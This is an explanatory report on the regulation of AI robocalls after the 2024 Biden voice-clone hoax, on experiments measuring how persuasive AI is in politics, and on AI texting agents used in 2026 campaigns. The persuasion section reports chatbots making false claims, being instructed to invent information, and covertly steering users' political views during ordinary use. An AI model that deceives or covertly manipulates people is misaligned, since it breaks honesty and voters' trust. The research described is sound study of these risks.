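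Steve Kramer, a Democratic consultant, had used voice-cloning software to imitate Biden's speech in the message, according to Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls*. EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026) reported that the FCC said the consultant responsible had been working with Dean Phillips, Biden's primary challenger.

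In May 2024, the FCC proposed a $6 million fine against Kramer, the person behind the calls, and a $2 million fine against a company that had apparently broken its rules against illegal robocalls (FCC, *Commissioner Gomez Approves Enforcement and National Security Proposals*, 2024). Lingo, the phone company that carried the calls, paid a $1 million civil penalty that August, and the FCC imposed the $6 million fine on Kramer in September (Token Runner, *Robocalls Before the Midterms*, 2026).

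New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him on all 22 counts on June 13, 2025. Other defendants in a civil case over the calls had accepted a judgment two weeks before the acquittal, and on November 20 the court entered a default judgment and an injunction against Kramer. He had not contested the case, so the court did not rule on the merits of his defense.

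### Whether the wrong was automation or deception

The FCC's case against Kramer rested mainly on deception. Gomez (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, wrote that he had apparently acted with "the intent to defraud New Hampshire voters" and had "spoofed" the calls, meaning that recipients' phones displayed a false number. Federal law forbids spoofing only if the caller means to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC therefore had to show Kramer's intent as well as the equipment he used.

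Robocalls that mislead voters can be made without AI. In 2020, tens of thousands of prospective voters in majority-Black areas received robocalls falsely warning that people who voted by mail could face arrest and debt collection. Prosecutors charged the two men behind the calls, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, and the FCC fined them about $5.1 million under the TCPA. The calls violated the TCPA because they delivered a recording to cellphones without consent, and would have violated it even if the message had been true.

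The table compares the consent rule with the presence of deception in five versions of an unsolicited call.

| The call | Does the caller need consent? | Does it deceive voters? |
|---|---|---|
| False message in a cloned voice, to a cellphone | Yes | Yes |
| False message in an ordinary recording, to a cellphone | Yes | Yes |
| False message in a cloned voice, to a home landline | No, for up to three calls in 30 days | Yes |
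| False message from a live caller who dials by hand | No | Yes |
| Correct polling hours in an AI voice, to a cellphone | Yes | No |

The two columns match in only two rows. A limit on repeated calls would have been no more effective against Kramer, since one call per voter is enough to spread a lie about election day.

Automation still made the hoax easier to carry out, because a machine lets one person make the calls without persuading anyone else to take part. At the 1991 average of 60 calls a day per person, a live phone bank would need 167 people to call 10,000 voters in one day. Each of them would have to agree to lie, and any of them could tell a reporter.

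The consent rule is also easier to enforce than a law against deception. An investigator has to show that the voice was artificial or recorded, that the call went to a cellphone, and that the recipient hadn't agreed. The investigator doesn't have to prove that the message was false or that the caller knew it. Prosecutors in New Hampshire tried to prove deception and lost, although a criminal case also requires stronger proof than a civil one.

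Neither rule does much to deter a person who expects to break the law. Fortune quoted a warning that "true dark hats" know they are breaking the law and tend to disregard the stakes. Kramer's calls were already illegal when he made them. A phone company is more likely to respond to a fine, because it has a business to protect and can refuse to carry suspicious traffic.

### What the FCC ruled in February 2024

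The FCC had begun an inquiry into AI calls before the hoax. On February 8, 2024, eighteen days after the hoax calls, it voted unanimously to confirm that an AI-generated voice is "artificial" under the TCPA. The decision was a declaratory ruling, which interprets existing law.

The Act names two kinds of voice. A "prerecorded" voice is one recorded before the call, and it can be a human being's. An "artificial" voice is one that a machine produces, even if it produces the words during the call. An AI agent that composes an answer to a voter's question is therefore using an artificial voice, although it isn't playing a recording. A cloned voice is also artificial, because the person it resembles didn't say the words.

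The FCC also ruled that the Act makes no exception for technology that a caller presents as the equivalent of a live agent. Even if a person dials the number, listens in, or stands by to take over, the voter still hears an artificial voice. One click by a volunteer could take a system outside the definition of an autodialer, but a click doesn't exempt an artificial voice because it doesn't change what the voter hears. The Federal Trade Commission's staff reached a similar conclusion in 2016 about soundboards, whose operators choose which recordings to play.

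The ruling does not forbid AI robocalls, though Fortune reported it as a ban. According to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Proposes New Rules for AI Generated Calls and Texts*, the ruling requires callers to get consent beforehand unless the call is for an emergency or falls under an exemption. Callers must also say who is responsible for the call and, in certain cases, offer a way to opt out. These rules already applied to recordings.

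A campaign may therefore use an AI voice to call the cellphone of anyone who has agreed to such calls. If Kramer had obtained consent from every voter he called, he would have met the TCPA's consent rule, but the calls would still have been fraudulent.

Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, trial judges in private TCPA suits no longer have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act, including this ruling, so a caller could still argue that a conversational AI voice isn't "artificial". The argument would be difficult to win, because the FCC's interpretation is close to the ordinary meaning of the word. The courts rejected the FCC's broad definition of an autodialer, but that definition had no such support in the statute.

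### The proposed definition of an AI-generated call

In August 2024 the FCC proposed additional rules for calls that use AI. Under the definition in the Federal Register, a call is "AI-generated" if "any technology or tool" produced its artificial or recorded voice, or the wording of a text message. The tool must use "computational technology or other machine learning" to process natural language and produce words for the person called. The definition names predictive algorithms and large language models as examples, and it covers only outbound calls.

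This definition would cover much more than deepfakes. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* notes that schools use robocalls to announce closures and clinics use them to remind patients of appointments. If a school typed its announcement into a text-to-speech program, the call would probably count as AI-generated. So would a call from someone who can't speak and uses a device that reads typed words aloud. A volunteer's text message would arguably count if the phone's predictive keyboard had suggested the wording.

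The definition would also exclude some of the most deceptive calls. A recorded call in which an actor imitated Biden would not count as AI-generated, and neither would the 2020 hoax, which used no AI voice.

The FCC asked commenters whether its proposed definition was too broad or too narrow, and proposed an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to communicate. It also asked whether it needed a definition at all, given that the Act already covers artificial voices. According to the National Law Review, the agency's earlier draft did not include this question. The FCC was concerned that without a definition, callers might not know when they had to disclose their use of AI.

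The proposed duties were mainly disclosures:

- People asked to consent to artificial-voice calls would learn that their consent might include AI-generated ones.
- People asked to consent to autodialed texts would get a similar notice about AI-generated content.
- A caller using an AI voice would have to say so at the beginning of each call.

The FCC also considered requiring a special tone or icon, and letting people refuse AI voices while still accepting other robocalls. It asked whether existing consent to recorded calls should also cover AI calls. Banks and other large callers had collected many such agreements, and asking for new consent would be expensive. But someone who agreed to a recorded reminder years ago probably did not expect a conversation with a machine.

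The American Association of Political Consultants, which had brought the *Barr* case, objected that campaigns on small budgets might have to give up AI because they couldn't afford to comply or to defend themselves against accusations (AAPC 2024). It gave the example of two campaigns making get-out-the-vote calls, one of which uses a clone of the candidate's voice with the candidate's permission. It argued that the rule would penalize that campaign for using AI to do something it could have done less efficiently by other means.

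The example is a good test of the proposal because a candidate who approves both the words and the voice has not impersonated anyone. The disclosure would take a few seconds of the call, and the larger burden is the risk of lawsuits if a campaign leaves it out. AARP, the organization for older Americans, thought the disclosure was worth these burdens because AI scams are especially dangerous for seniors and a disclosure would put them on their guard.

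EPIC and other consumer groups suggested a narrower focus on the AI calls they considered likely to deceive or confuse people, which are those that hold a conversation or clone a person's voice to misrepresent the caller. Under that approach, the fake Biden call would need additional disclosure but the school's synthetic announcement would not. The legal line would depend less on automation and more on what the recipient is likely to believe.

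The comment period closed in October 2024, and the FCC does not appear to have adopted the definition since. When the agency asked for comments on political AI calls in September 2026, it cited the general consent rule for artificial voices but no rule specific to AI.

Louisiana, Tennessee and Vermont enacted their own disclosure laws in 2026, EconoTimes reported. According to Token Runner, Louisiana's law explicitly covers phone calls and requires any call that uses AI to speak in a public figure's voice to disclose this at the start. Tennessee and Vermont require disclosures at the start and end of AI audio, but their laws don't mention calls. A tracker from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, listed 31 states with election-deepfake laws in force in late October. Unlike the TCPA, Louisiana's rule depends on whose voice the listener hears.

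### Club for Growth's petition

On August 31, 2026, nine weeks before the midterm elections, Club for Growth asked the FCC to let all political callers use artificial or prerecorded voices, including AI voices, in noncommercial calls to cellphones without the recipients' consent. Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, planned to spend $175 million on the elections, according to Shepardson's *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls* (2026).

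The group called its request a waiver. An agency can waive its own rule but not an Act of Congress. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) noted that the petition also sought an exemption from the TCPA itself. Congress allows the FCC to exempt calls to cellphones only if the recipient isn't charged for them, and the group accepted that condition.

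The Dispute Index reports that the petitioning group also offered to follow the conditions that apply to landlines. Each caller could make no more than three calls to a line in any 30 days, would include an automated way to opt out in each call, and would keep its own do-not-call list. This offer is the best part of the group's case, because Congress made the cellphone rule stricter when customers paid for each incoming call, and most no longer do. Voters with landlines may already receive the calls that the petition would allow to cellphones.

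The petition also argued that the current rules "chill important political speech". The group's president, David McIntosh, said it wanted political speech to be treated the same as wireless calls about package deliveries, bank accounts and doctor's appointments, and that talking with a voter deserves no less constitutional protection than "a delivery update".

McIntosh is right that courts protect political speech more strongly than delivery notices, but the calls also differ in the caller's relationship to the recipient. Someone expecting a package has usually ordered it, and a bank or clinic is calling its own customer or patient, while a campaign is often calling a stranger. Courts have accepted exemptions from robocall laws that depend on such a relationship. An exemption for political calls would depend on the subject of the call, and a court might strike it down, as the Supreme Court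 did the exception for calls to collect government debt.

Club for Growth made a more practical argument, that AI tools would help it reach voters in more languages. A campaign may well have no volunteers who speak Vietnamese or Haitian Creole. Since the Supreme Court narrowed the definition of an autodialer, a campaign has been able to text a whole voter list without permission, so it could text voters in Vietnamese to ask for consent to an AI call in that language. But many people would probably ignore the text.

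The loss would be more serious for polling. The group said the change would make polls more accurate by helping pollsters reach more voters. A poll that includes only people who agreed beforehand to an AI call could be badly unrepresentative. But polls also depend on people choosing to answer, and fewer might pick up if many more organizations could make unsolicited calls.

Club for Growth also rejected the word "robocall", arguing, according to Shepardson, that a human starts the call to the cellphone and an AI agent then conducts an interview. That might help the group under the autodialer rule but not under the voice rule, which is presumably why it needed to ask for an exemption. Schenck, in *AI-generated political robocalls could flood your phone if FCC green-lights petition* (2026), quotes the group's claim that this would be a "beneficial use of AI" consistent with the goals of the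 FCC and the administration.

### The replies to the petition

The opponents' first objection was to the volume of calls. *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026) gave the National Consumer Law Center's view that the three-call limit would be meaningless because so many campaigns, political committees and nonprofits could each use it. The landline cap has the same weakness.

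The center also objected that callers would have ten days to act on a request to stop calling. A voter who asked on October 24 might still get calls until election day on November 3. The three-call limit reduces this problem, because a caller who has already phoned once can make at most two more calls.

Common Cause, Public Citizen, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups argued more bluntly in a joint comment that robocalls are hated, that almost nobody wants to hear about politics from "AI-generated strangers", and that the calls would enrage many of the 98 percent of Americans who have a cellphone. This argument directly supports a consent rule, since people who do want the calls can agree to them.

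Other opponents worried more about deception. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". She said that dark money groups, which don't disclose their donors, had already used AI likenesses of candidates to deliver inflammatory comments. Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, warned that campaigns could imitate an opponent's voice.

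The petition wouldn't make such impersonation legal, because some state and federal laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply, as ABC News noted. But Tim Harper, who leads the elections team at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said the change would weaken a major deterrent just before an election, when the harm would be greatest. The New Hampshire case supports him. Without the consent rule, authorities would have to rely on laws that require them to prove deception, and the FCC's $6 million fine in that case came eight months after the primary.

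AI chatbots can state falsehoods as facts and tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, so the consumer law center also feared that conversational AI calls could distort the facts and push people toward extremism. These calls are also harder to check than recordings. A reporter needs only one copy of a recording because every voter hears the same words, but ten thousand voters talking to an AI might hear ten thousand different answers.

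The three-call limit was designed for recordings and doesn't depend on how long a call lasts. Three ten-minute conversations with an AI agent count the same toward it as three 30-second recorded messages, though they take 20 times as long.

Gomez also objected to the timing, saying people reasonably expect the rules that protect them from robocalls "to hold steady while they decide how to vote". That objection applied to a decision in October 2026 but would not apply between elections.

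### The FCC's response

On September 4, the FCC asked for comments on the petition, and it accepted replies until October 19. The Associated Press reported that the agency could decide as soon as late October. But on October 19 a spokesperson told Reuters that the agency had "zero plans" to act on the petition, according to Token Runner. The FCC also told Al Jazeera that asking for comments was routine, EconoTimes reported.

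On October 28, six days before the election, the docket still had no order granting or denying the petition. A later decision could matter for future elections, because the petition's arguments about free speech, languages and polling don't depend on the midterms.

### Why callers have found the voice rule harder to escape

The FCC's September notice also asked for comments on a May 2026 petition from Joe Shields. He had asked the agency to rule that a peer-to-peer texting system is an autodialer if it uses "a perfunctory human being" only to click send on thousands of texts an hour. The two requests show the difference between the Act's triggers, because Shields wanted the FCC to bring a redesigned system back under the law, while Club for Growth wanted such a system excluded.

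The Supreme Court's 2021 decision is a serious obstacle to Shields's request, because a texting platform that only works from a voter list doesn't need a number generator. But Club for Growth could not keep the AI voice and avoid the consent rule through any redesign, because voters would still hear an artificial voice if it changed the software, bought its own servers or had a person dial every number.

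Having a person speak is the only change that reliably takes a call outside the voice rule. It restores the limit on the number of calls and the caller's ability to respond, while a click on a texting platform barely restores either.

The rule will still be hard to apply when a volunteer speaks to voters in her own words while software changes her accent or makes her sound like the candidate. She can hear a refusal, and her time limits the number of calls, but the voice the voter hears is at least partly artificial. If the rule depends strictly on what the voter hears, the volunteer may need the voter's consent even though most of the reasons for the rule don't apply.

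Violations are also becoming harder to prove. In 1991 anybody could recognize a recording, because it didn't answer questions. A voter who has a fluent conversation with an AI agent may not realize that no person was on the line, and the evidence may be in the campaign's own records. People suing over autodialers had the same difficulty. The rule that the FCC proposed in 2024 would have helped by requiring callers to disclose the use of AI on each call. A dishonest caller could have left out the disclosure, but that would have been a separate violation.

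The voice rule also does not cover text messages. Instead of calling a million strangers, a campaign can have an AI agent hold text conversations with them, using numbers from a voter list, without asking for their consent.

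## Experiments on what makes AI persuasive, 2025 and 2026

An AI agent that texts strangers could help a campaign by talking to more voters than volunteers can and by persuading more of those it talks to. Rules on volume and automation mainly restrict the number of contacts, so they limit persuasion only to the extent that persuasion depends on that number. Researchers have recently measured how much AI changes people's political views and tried to find out why. Their results bear on the number of people a campaign reaches, the number of messages it sends to each of them, and its throughput, or how fast it delivers text or speech within a conversation. Phone rules and carriers' limits apply to the first two but not to throughput.

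### Facts, model size and personal data

The largest of these experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 British adults recruited online. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. *Science* published the paper in December 2025 (LSE, *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, 2025).

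A conversation with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A rule that counts a text broadcast and a chat as one contact each ignores this difference. The extra persuasion could come from the exchange itself or from the larger amount of material, since a nine-minute chat probably contains far more than 200 words.

Personal data, a common worry about AI in politics, did little to make the models more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the participant's own explanation of their views, and trained others on details such as age, ideology and party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Using ten times more computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points. Later training by the developer could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5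 points in persuasiveness.

Campaigns don't need the largest models to persuade people. Researchers had a small open-source model draft several replies, then trained a second model to choose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched one version of GPT-4o. A campaign could run a model of that size on its own computer, where no AI company's usage policy applies.

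The most persuasive of eight strategies was to tell the model to supply facts and evidence. This moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

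More claims also meant more false ones. About 81 percent of claims were accurate overall, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the share was 62 percent when it was told to use information and 78 percent when it was given other instructions. The false claims didn't seem to make the models more persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to make up its information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. A limit on the number of claims might therefore remove some false ones without an official having to judge whether any claim is true.

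### AI against debaters and canvassers

If the quantity of information is what persuades, an AI should out-persuade even a skilled person, who can't type as fast. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The 6,923 people targeted for persuasion were paid online participants who weren't told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The first three experiments were about British policy questions, and a typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes.

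In most groups, the best human persuaders won up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did relative to the AI. The debaters included four world champions, and they chose the issues that everyone argued. The typical canvasser had held around 10,000 conversations in their career. The table gives each group's effect compared with a chat about a non-political subject.

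| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 paid hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
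| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their own conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement of about one point was too small to distinguish from chance. Compared only with the AI in the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

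None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Of the people who began by opposing the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups.

### What happened when the researchers slowed the AI down

In the second experiment, the researchers also tested an AI that had to write messages about as long as the debaters' and spend as long writing them.

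| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 |
| AI at full speed | 294 | Under 1 |

The measured difference in persuasion between the slowed AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The slowed AI still did much better than most of the humans. At full speed, the AI had moved people by nearly 14 points. Slowing it reduced that effect by 4.2 points to about 9.6, which is about 70 percent of the full effect and about twice what ordinary online workers achieved.

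The slowed AI kept people talking for as many turns as the fast one, so the difference didn't come from longer conversations. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. People rated its arguments as weaker and said they learned less, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much. These results fit the idea that the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it delivers.

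The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, however. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54 percent, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies an increase from about three to between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Each claim may be more persuasive when a person makes it, or a claim may add less once a conversation already contains several. The experiment also changed length and delay together, so it doesn't show which of the two a rule would need to limit.

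An earlier American experiment suggests that length matters. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with persuasive videos in two studies with about 10,400 participants in total. In the second study, the typical chatbot wrote 281 words over five turns, about 56 words a turn, with no artificial delay. Campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were at least as persuasive. By contrast, a study in *Nature* found that chatbots swayed people toward a candidate more effectively than video or television ads, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*.

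### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again contacted the people from their contest with the debaters and canvassers, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a chat with GPT-4o remained after one month.

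Because persuasion fades, a conversation in the last week of a campaign matters more than one the previous winter. A cap on contacts in the 30 days before an election would cover the period when persuasion has the least time to fade before the vote, although the FCC chose its 30-day window for recorded calls to limit annoyance.

The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid, and few strangers will discuss policy for 14 minutes outside such a setting. All the conversations were in text, so they don't show how an AI voice would compare with a person on the telephone. The persuaders were strangers to the participants, whereas a volunteer may be texting a friend or neighbor.

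### Persuading people to act

Campaigns often want supporters to vote or give money more than they want to change opponents' minds. In the last of the four experiments, an AI and 18 canvassers each tried to get people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. A few months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The researchers didn't run a slowed AI in this experiment, so it's unclear whether throughput explains the gap.

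In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website, and only those who finished counted as signing. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

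The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that won the most signatures. Instructing the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change people's minds, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for asking people to plan how they would act. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, but won signatures mostly from those who did.

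A limit on throughput might thus make an AI worse at winning over opponents but leave it almost as good at mobilizing supporters. It also wouldn't address any harm from pressing sympathetic voters to give money. The petition experiments didn't limit throughput, so this is an inference from the weak role information played in them.

### Reaching people more often

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can gradually change people's minds while they use it for other things. They built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' existing views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when a conversation gave it a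 natural opening.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. At the end, a separate group had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject, which moved opinions by 0.49 points. The researchers estimated that the open conversation would have shifted a yes-or-no vote on the policy by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by one point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

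The main difficulty was bringing up basic income. Participants with the persuasive assistant held 92,308 conversations with it over the eight weeks, but after five weeks it had mentioned basic income to only a third of those participants. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested conversation topics, and the share rose to 60 percent. If the whole effect came from the participants who heard basic income mentioned, the effect on them was less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

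These results are evidence against the idea that automation is persuasive merely because a machine can repeat itself. But people who had the persuasive assistant averaged only two or three conversations that mentioned the policy. The experiment is also better evidence of what an AI company could do with its own assistant than of what a campaign could do, because an assistant has to wait for a relevant conversation, while a campaign's texting agent can send the first message and choose its subject.

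Campaigns that use AI chatbots still need voters to reply. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine outreach from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. Some read about a human campaigner and others about an AI chatbot. In both countries, people rated the chatbot version worse on five of six measures. On seven-point scales, they found it about half a point less acceptable and rated the organization behind it lower by a similar amount. They were also more inclined to avoid future contact from the campaign.

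Willingness to take part was the exception, and was the same for the AI as for a human. Public dislike may therefore do little to reduce the number of conversations an AI campaign can start. It may instead reduce the public's trust in campaigns, and if voters began avoiding all outreach, campaigns that never used AI would suffer too. This is a reason to limit the total number of AI contacts each voter receives, which caps on individual callers do not do. The evidence for it is modest, because participants reacted to a short description rather than to a message on their own phones.

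### What it costs to reach voters

Running the model cost Chen and colleagues about five cents per conversation in 2025. At that price, one conversation with each of the roughly 174 million registered voters in the United States would cost about $8.7 million. This assumes that every voter answers and keeps talking, and that finding and contacting them costs nothing.

The researchers measured the missing cost by trying to recruit people, then divided it by the number of people each conversation would persuade. They assumed that one conversation in twenty gains a lasting supporter, based on the roughly five-point effect that remained about a month after their first experiment.

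| Way of getting people to talk | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Ads on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| Ads on Meta's platforms offering $1 to take part | $2.64 | $53 |
| A paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |

Almost all the cost comes from getting conversations started. If a campaign could talk with every registered voter at $3.68 per conversation, it would spend about $640 million, more than seventy times the cost of computing alone.

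But it couldn't buy that many conversations at any such price. The paid offer appeared to 8,253 people, and 73 of them, or about one in 113, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The researchers estimated that showing it to 130 million adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. This would cost about $4 million at the trial's prices, but the survey panel had only about 110,000 American members. A gain of 57,000 votes could decide a close state but is tiny in a national electorate. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on AI in the 2024 elections, likewise gives the difficulty of reaching target audiences as one reason people have overestimated AI's influence.

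Chen and colleagues estimate that ordinary video ads cost $100 per person persuaded, which makes the chatbot look cheaper. But they assumed that the chatbot would keep its entire effect in real life, while ads would keep only 1 percent of the effect measured in a survey, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. With the experts' median estimate of 14 percent, the ads would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than any of the chatbot figures.

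The estimates also predate campaigns' use of AI agents to text voter lists, which is a cheaper way to start conversations than advertising. A rule requiring consent before an AI agent contacts anyone would restore some of the cost of recruiting voters without limiting what the agent says to those who agree to talk.

### What a limit on throughput would do

Suppose a rule barred campaign software from sending any voter more than 55 words every 90 seconds. A sender would know exactly where the line was, and an investigator wouldn't need to interpret the messages. The length and time of each message on the voter's phone would be the evidence, an advantage that people suing over autodialers never had.

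Carriers already do something loosely similar by counting long texts as several segments. A 294-word reply would fill about eleven segments and a 55-word reply about three. But T-Mobile applies its limit to a sender's daily total, not to each conversation.

The rule would probably make AI less persuasive, but still more persuasive than ordinary campaigning. In the experiment, the AI slowed to human speed was as persuasive as trained debaters who had prepared for weeks. Most campaign volunteers are probably closer to the ordinary online workers or the canvassers, who moved people by 4.7 and 6.9 points. To reduce the AI to their level, a legislature would need to set a limit well below human speed, and the experiments don't show how low.

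A rule holding software to human typing speed would not reduce the number of conversations. A volunteer who spends 90 seconds writing to one voter can't write to another during that time, but software can wait 90 seconds in each of 100,000 conversations at once. Human typing speed used to limit both how much one voter heard and how many voters a campaign could talk to, and the rule would restore only the first limit.

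A campaign could also work around the rule by spreading its argument over more replies or several days, packing more facts into each sentence, or sending a link to a long page. The rule would need a separate limit on total words per voter to stop campaigns from spreading the argument out.

Slowing the AI also raised people's ratings of how human it seemed by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale. A law that made chatbots write at human speed would make it easier to pass them off as volunteers, so legislators would also have to require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Disclosure might not make them less persuasive, since in one of the American experiments a chatbot that said it was an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human.

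The strongest objection to a word limit is that some voters want the information. Someone who asks how a tax plan would affect a family of four may need an answer longer than 55 words, and a limit would reduce the depth of discussion that the Supreme Court protected in *Buckley*. Exempting answers to voters' questions would help, but persuasive conversations consist largely of those answers. A law that applied only to political conversations would also face strict scrutiny, as Montana's robocall law did.

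None of these experiments tested a throughput limit on voters in everyday life. In the laboratory, paid participants waited a minute and a half for each reply and kept talking. Unpaid voters might give up, in which case the limit would have a stronger effect than it did in the experiment. Or they might not notice the delay, since people are used to waiting for texts.

A field trial could randomly assign voters to a fast AI, a slowed AI, a volunteer or no contact, and survey them later. The follow-up survey would be expensive. If the fast AI's 4.2-point advantage over the slowed one faded at the same rate as the AI's overall effect did, only about 0.6 points would remain after ten months. Detecting a difference that small reliably would take about 28,000 respondents in each group, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points in people's answers.

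## AI text conversations with voters, 2025 and 2026

In the 2026 midterm campaign, vendors sold candidates AI agents that converse with voters by text, as experimental chatbots had done with paid participants. A campaign texts people on a voter list, and software answers anyone who writes back. Most public information about these systems comes from the companies selling them, because the campaigns that buy them prefer not to discuss them. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political, said that some candidates want to protect their "secret sauce" and that nobody knows how the public will react, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026).

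### Who sends the first text and who answers

Eric Wilson, the Republican strategist who criticized OpenAI's campaign rules, told NPR that in almost all cases a person writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over once the voter replies. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes a more automated process at Convos, a company that launched in 2025 under the name PubSent:

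1. The campaign supplies the candidate's biography, positions and event details.
2. Convos uses this material to train an AI agent.
3. The agent sends short "starter texts" to voters.
4. When a voter replies, the agent answers, and it stops if the voter asks it to, even in indirect words.

Since *Duguid*, a campaign has had little legal reason to prefer one arrangement over the other.

The AI's main contribution is answering voters' replies to the first text. In peer-to-peer texting, volunteers clicked "send" and wrote the replies, and the writing could take more time. Tom Carroll, the head of Convos, said his agent responds within 30 seconds in any language, and called it "the greatest volunteer you've ever had". He advises campaigns to drop the long fundraising-style text and open with a sentence, an introduction and a question.

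### How many conversations the vendors claim

NPR reported that the agents can talk with thousands of voters at once. Convos said it worked with ten campaigns in 2025, aimed for more than 100 in 2026, and had reached about half that number by July.

Santalucia gave more detailed figures for Vector Political. He said about 5 to 10 percent of people respond, and 10 to 20 percent of those go on to exchange ten or more texts. The firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. If each text went to a different person, 125,000 to 250,000 people would have replied, far more than the number of conversations. The firm may count only exchanges of ten or more texts as conversations, which would give 12,500 to 50,000. Texting many voters several times could also explain some of the gap. About one text in a hundred led to what the firm calls a conversation.

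### The Wisconsin Supreme Court election

The best-documented use came before the April 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. One message, quoted in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), asked whether the voter had questions about Taylor's record and continued, "I'm a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions".

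The group said that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, or about one in 110, well below the response rate Vector Political claimed. Deseret News (2026) reported that the conversations took place in less than three weeks. Taylor won by a large margin, but the chatbot's effect is unknown because nobody compared the voters who received texts with similar voters who didn't. If one conversation in twenty won a lasting supporter, as Chen and colleagues assumed in their cost estimates, 10,000 conversations would have produced about 500 votes.

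Carroll described the work as what grassroots organizers had always wanted to do, "but at a scale that just has not been possible". But the system held only about 500 conversations a day, or 10,000 over 20 days. If each took ten minutes, eleven volunteers working eight-hour days could have handled them. AI would have been more useful in the minutes after a large batch of texts went out, when many people reply at once, and for voters who don't write in English. The system reached so many people mainly because it sent 1.1 million texts, which campaigns could already do without AI.

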